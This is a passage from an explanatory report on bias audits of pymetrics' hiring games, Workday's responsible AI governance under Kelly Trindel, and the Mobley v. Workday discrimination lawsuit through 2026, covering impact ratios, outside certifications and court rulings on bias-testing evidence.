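The 2021 paper had already answered the objection about money by arguing that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, few people could afford to do them, and graduate students would end up working for nothing. Because pymetrics paid in advance, it could not withhold money over a bad result. This is a good answer about payment, but it doesn't address the joint authorship. The auditors and pymetrics agreed to write the paper together only after the audit was over, and it is hard to imagine the chief executive co-authoring a paper that said her company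 had failed. But the auditors could still have published their own report, which reaches the same conclusions. The conflict of interest is therefore a better reason to distrust the choice of questions than to distrust the findings.

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, presents the case as an example of accountability "done well". Kun's definition requires an outside body that can demand information about a system, discuss it with those responsible and impose a sanction. Pymetrics supplied the information, but Kun acknowledges that the audit skipped the discussion stage and that the only sanction was publication of the results. Kun relies on the 2021 paper and adds no new evidence about the models. The favorable verdict seems to reflect how little scrutiny other companies had allowed.

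### Learning from current staff

In 2016 Trindel warned that a model trained on current employees tends to repeat past hiring. The pymetrics method addresses part of this problem. If a firm's best-rated staff are mostly white men, and the model learns to give higher scores to ways of playing that are more common among white men, testing the model on the bias group should reveal the gap, and pymetrics can remove the features that cause it.

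But the model still favors people who resemble current staff in other ways. Using outsiders as the out group, rather than the client's weaker employees, makes this worse. If everyone at a firm is unusually cautious, including those who do their jobs badly, the model may link caution with success. Equal pass rates also don't correct unfair performance ratings, which help decide who counts as a high performer. A firm could end up with employees of different sexes and races who all think alike. Trindel also warned of this in 2016.

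The method also depends on the bias group resembling the people who apply. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this. It uses records of about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics models scored for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company could not edit or veto the research. Across all applications, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Pymetrics' own researchers had reported similarly good aggregate results.

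The four-fifths rule applies to each job, though, and when Bommasani and colleagues analyzed positions separately, the results were worse. They found adverse impact only where a position's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. 10.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3% on Asian applicants. The affected positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants to those positions at the same rate as the most successful group, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications.

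These figures show that models that passed on the bias group before release could still fail with real applicants. This does not contradict the Northeastern audit, which covered only the pre-release check, but it makes the exclusion of later checks look like the audit's most serious gap. Pymetrics may have replaced some of the failing models, as it said it would.

The figures are also uncertain in both directions. Only about 40% of applicants reported their race, partly because some employers did not let pymetrics ask, and Bommasani and colleagues think they have probably underestimated the problem. But the applicants came from all over the world, so US law may not cover many of the positions.

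Many employers' use of the same vendor created another problem that the four-fifths rule does not address. Pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendations. The models rejected about 42% of applications on average, so the share would have been roughly 3% if the four results had been independent. In a simulation, each of 939 applicants received a recommendation from at least 52 of 495 models. But few people apply for that many jobs, and someone recommended by only a tenth of the models could easily spend months applying for jobs whose models would reject them.

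### After the sale

Harver, another hiring-technology company, bought pymetrics in August 2022 and kept the games. In June 2023 the auditing firm BABL AI reviewed the platform under New York City's law on automated hiring tools. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023) describes the same twelve core games and gives a favorable opinion on bias testing that the company presented. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the city's guidance does not distinguish between results for each position and results that a vendor has pooled across employers. They want auditors to measure each position separately.

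## Responsible AI at Workday

Trindel probably joined Workday in early 2021. In *From Risk to Readiness*, a Workday webinar with the chemical company Dow, Trindel mentioned having been at Workday for five years. The recording is undated, but the speakers talked about returning from the Christmas break and advertised an event on February 5, so they probably recorded it in January 2026. Workday sells software for payroll, accounting, recruiting and managing staff, so Trindel's work now extended to AI unrelated to hiring.

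Trindel started in Corporate Affairs, tracking new AI rules from the local to the international level, then set up Workday's Machine Learning Trust Program and became head of machine learning trust. The company later renamed this work responsible AI. Trindel's title changed too, but it is unclear when. Aptitude Research (2024) used "Chief Responsible AI Officer" in May 2024. A year later, *Kelly Trindel* (2025), the notes to Wharton professor Kevin Werbach's interview for The Road to Accountable AI, still used "Head of Responsible AI", perhaps from an old biography. Trindel used the "chief" title in the Dow webinar, but no later source seems to confirm who held the post in December 2026.

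### How Workday reviews a hiring feature

Workday committed itself to ethical AI in 2019, before Trindel arrived. She later set out the company's principles in *Workday’s Continued Diligence to Ethical AI and ML Trust*, which are to amplify human potential, benefit society, be transparent and fair, and protect data. She wrote that, as a result, Workday avoids building tools for intrusive monitoring of workers' productivity.

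Workday described its procedures in *How Workday has built a governance regime for Responsible AI* (2024), a guest article for techUK, a British technology trade body. Suppose a product manager wants to add a feature that compares résumés with a job posting and shows recruiters how well each applicant matches, similar to Candidate Skills Match, which Workday already sells. The new feature would go through roughly the following steps.

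The product manager first answers questions about what the technology will do. Trindel said in the webinar that the questionnaire skips questions made unnecessary by earlier answers, so low-risk projects can move on quickly. The answers determine the feature's sensitivity level, based on how it could affect people. The same text-matching software might therefore be low-risk for sorting invoices and high-risk for ranking applicants.

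The sensitivity level determines which guidelines the developers have to follow. Workday wants human review of AI output and disclosure to customers in every product. For the résumé feature, the developers would probably also have to reduce bias, make the results explainable and monitor the feature after release. Trindel described another safeguard for high-risk products, "location exclusion", which lets a customer switch off a feature in particular places, for example Germany or New York City.

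Customers receive a fact sheet on how Workday developed and assessed the feature, and they decide whether to turn it on. Workday says it tests for bias but describes the testing in much more general terms than pymetrics did. Pymetrics published its testing code and used the four-fifths rule as its pass mark. Workday's article for techUK gives no pass mark or results.

Trindel's team also relies on "champions", employees elsewhere in the company who advise their colleagues on the guidelines. According to TechRadar's *Things are getting a little bit scary*, they sit on all product teams and consider ideas from the earliest stage. An advisory board of senior executives, chaired by the general counsel, ranks above them. It approves changes to the program and advises on unusual cases. Workday has also described the board as "managed by" its chief responsible AI officer, who presumably runs it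 day to day.

The team is part of the legal department, though it includes data scientists and product and policy specialists. This gives Trindel a powerful sponsor in the chief legal officer, Rich Sauer. She said in the webinar that he had begun setting up a similar program at Microsoft. The drawback is that the legal department also has to defend the company's products when someone sues.

### What outsiders have checked

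Almost everything known about these procedures comes from Workday, but two outside firms have assessed the program, which is decent evidence that it exists in practice. Workday (2025) announced in June 2025 that Schellman had certified it under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and that Coalfire had attested that it followed the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Mandy Pote of Coalfire said that Workday had explained the design of its practices and documented them.

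The evaluations are weaker evidence about any particular product. ISO 42001 sets requirements for running and improving an AI management system, and a company could meet them while selling a hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.70. Workday says the evaluations validated its commitment to "fairness testing", but it published no pass rates for its hiring tools with the announcement. The Northeastern auditors had at least examined pymetrics' code and rerun some of its tests. Workday also contributed technical advice to the NIST framework and was the agency's first case study of a company adopting it, so Workday had helped shape one of the two standards it was evaluated against.

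In June 2026, Workday launched Agent Passport, which tests AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) before customers use them and monitors them afterwards (Workday, 2026). The networking company Cisco is an outside tester. Two of the testing standards, OWASP's list of risks for language models and MITRE ATLAS, mainly concern security, so an agent could pass and still treat applicants unfairly.

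### Trindel on risk, customers and regulation

In the webinar, Trindel defined responsible AI as aligning AI systems with the law and human values. Trindel said that using AI in hiring carries a greater risk to fundamental rights, but "it doesn't mean that's bad or you shouldn't". Trindel also called it a misconception that governance is about slowing things down. That is a little too reassuring, since reviews that never delayed anything would not be worth much. Trindel described the response to a high-risk product as "hold on a minute", followed by more work on documenting safeguards.

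In 2016 Trindel told employers that they were responsible for understanding the tools they bought. At Workday, Trindel described a more shared responsibility, in which the vendor builds in safeguards and the customer decides where and how to use the product. The Dow representative who manages the company's relationship with Workday said an internal committee reviews AI features for human resources. But Dow also depends on Workday to work out how its tools can comply with laws around the world, because "we're just not staffed to figure all of that stuff out ourselves". Small employers are even less likely to be able to do this work alone.

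Trindel compared the EU's AI Act to GDPR, the bloc's privacy law, and noted that the Act regulates both developers and the organizations that use their products. Trindel also thought its distinction between higher- and lower-risk AI was practical for companies with limited resources, and said that "sometimes regulations are helpful". New York City and California were mentioned only as examples of places where a customer might not want to use a sensitive feature.

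Workday lobbies for what Trindel's article calls "workable, risk-based regulatory approaches". Trindel told the webinar audience that the company gives regulators feedback on what makes sense and "what would be easy for us to bring into our framework". Lawmakers need such information, but the rules easiest for Workday may not best protect applicants. Workday could easily meet a law requiring vendors to have a documented risk program, because it already has one, but a law requiring them to publish impact ratios for each job would be much harder to meet.

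Trindel had less to say about AI agents. When Trindel asked about AI replacing workers, Dow's representative said the company was not giving agents autonomy at this stage and expected workers to become managers who answer for what their agents do. Trindel agreed, adding that people should weigh automated tasks against the new jobs AI creates, such as those in AI governance. Governance isn't a very strong example, since a company needs far fewer people to review its AI than the AI could replace.

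### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in a California federal court on February 21, 2023. He said he had been rejected for more than 100 jobs he was qualified for, and alleged that Workday's screening software discriminated by race, age and disability. No court has found that it did. The rulings so far concern which claims can proceed, who can join them and what evidence each side must hand over.

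Mobley sued Workday, the vendor, rather than the employer, which an applicant would normally sue. The first dispute was over whether the discrimination laws applied to Workday. Mobley argued that it was an employment agency, an indirect employer or an agent of its customers. Workday replied that it only supplied software. According to LexisNexis' *Examining the Application of Anti-Discrimination Laws to the Use of AI Technology*, Workday also argued that an employer's agent could not be liable under these laws for work it did on the employer's behalf. The EEOC, Trindel's former agency, filed a brief in April 2024 supporting Mobley on all three theories.

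Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley revise it. On July 12, she rejected the employment-agency theory and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. She let the disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, making it their agent. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin relied on the number of rejections and their timing. Some arrived outside business hours and within an hour of the application.

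At that stage a judge has to take the plaintiff's allegations as true. A rejection in the middle of the night suggests automation, but it does not show that a biased model was responsible. The employer might have set a simple rule, such as rejecting anyone without a required license.

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could choose to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called the standard for this provisional approval a "low bar". That July the court included people screened with Spotlight and Fetch, tools from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought in 2024. Spotlight compares applications with a job's requirements, and Fetch suggests people for open jobs.

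### The fight over bias tests

The most direct evidence about the software would be Workday's own bias tests. In 2025 Mobley asked for the group membership data Workday had used to evaluate its models for bias. Workday answered that "no such data exists", according to an order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025). But Favro, a lawyer, explains in *AI Governance*, an analysis of the case, that Workday does test Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight and Fetch for bias. The two statements look contradictory because comparing groups normally requires knowing who belongs to each. Workday may have read the request narrowly, or it may use another method, such as changing the name on a résumé and checking whether the score changes.

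On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protected the bias-testing data. Workday had told the court that its lawyers selected the data and that the overall purpose of the tests was legal advice rather than business. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the plaintiffs pointed to a Workday fact sheet mentioning the testing and argued that the company could not both advertise the tests and keep them secret. Beeler held that Workday did not lose the privilege just by mentioning that the tests exist.

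Workday won the motion with this argument, but it does not fit easily with the company's description of its program, in which reducing bias is part of product development. If the tests are mainly for the lawyers, it is unclear how the results reach the developers who would have to fix a problem. Workday may run other tests for the developers.

Workday's *Trust by Design*, from around January 2026, calls the plaintiffs' claims "false" and says there is "no evidence" that its AI harms protected groups. Outsiders cannot properly assess that assurance without the test results. The statement is probably Trindel's, because the article is written in the first person by "Workday's Chief Responsible AI Officer", Trindel's title at about that time. Michelle Law, not Trindel, made the declaration that Favro cites in support of Workday's position on the testing data.

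Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to demand the data from them. She did order Workday to hand over its own EEO-1 reports. Workday uses the same AI tools in its own hiring, and the reports could show whether it knew of possible disparities.

### The June 2026 ruling

By 2026 three more people, Jill Hughes, Sheilah Johnson-Rocha and Faithlinh Rowe, had joined Mobley as named plaintiffs, and the case included claims of sex discrimination and claims under California law. On June 22 Lin refused to dismiss the California claims because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and operates its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that applicants in other states may therefore be able to use California's law.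 Under that law an agent is directly liable for its own conduct, so the plaintiffs don't have to show first that one of Workday's customers was liable.

Lin also let Hughes argue that hiring software can screen out people with disabilities by picking up indirect signs of illness, such as medical leave. Trindel had given the EEOC a similar warning in 2016, using late-night social media posts as an example. *Trust by Design* says that Workday's recruiting tools are not trained on protected characteristics such as disability, but that alone would not prevent them from picking up the indirect signs Hughes describes.

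Workday won two smaller points. Lin dismissed Rowe's claim that she was discriminated against as an Asian American and a theory that Workday was liable as a direct employer because it used the tools on its own applicants. The plaintiffs had added both without permission.

Judge Lin had let claims proceed but had not yet decided whether the plaintiffs could represent a class, although ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reported that she had ruled that a class action would go ahead. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether job applicants, as opposed to employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

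### Workday's case against a class action

More than 15,000 people have joined the age collective, and the plaintiffs now also want nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings from November 10, in which Workday opposed the new classes and asked Lin to break up the collective. Workday argues that a court would have to examine its role job by job, because the three tools came from two companies that trained them on different data, each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them, and recruiters make the decisions.

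Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the great majority of people who joined the collective. In their declarations, the plaintiffs said they were rejected by, or never heard back from, 112 employers that had turned on one of the tools and nearly 500 that had not. This is a serious problem for the collective, because its members must show that the software scored, sorted, ranked or screened them.

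It is much weaker evidence of whether the tools discriminate. Most applicants for most jobs get a rejection or no answer, whatever software the employer uses. Suppose employers without the tools interview 10% of younger applicants and 9% of older ones, while employers with them interview 10% and 6%. Both groups of employers would turn down over 90% of older applicants, but the impact ratio would fall from 0.90 to 0.60.

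The plaintiffs need applicants' ages to make that comparison. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data they obtained did not include ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. Applicant data has been hard to get partly because some customers told the plaintiffs to request it from Workday, which the court says does not control it. The plaintiffs' lawyers have also been slow. In a January 2026 order published by Justia, the court wrote that they appeared not to have reviewed, or even downloaded, entire volumes of documents for several months.

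Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If Workday wins, the named plaintiffs can still pursue their own claims, but the thousands of others would probably have to sue separately.
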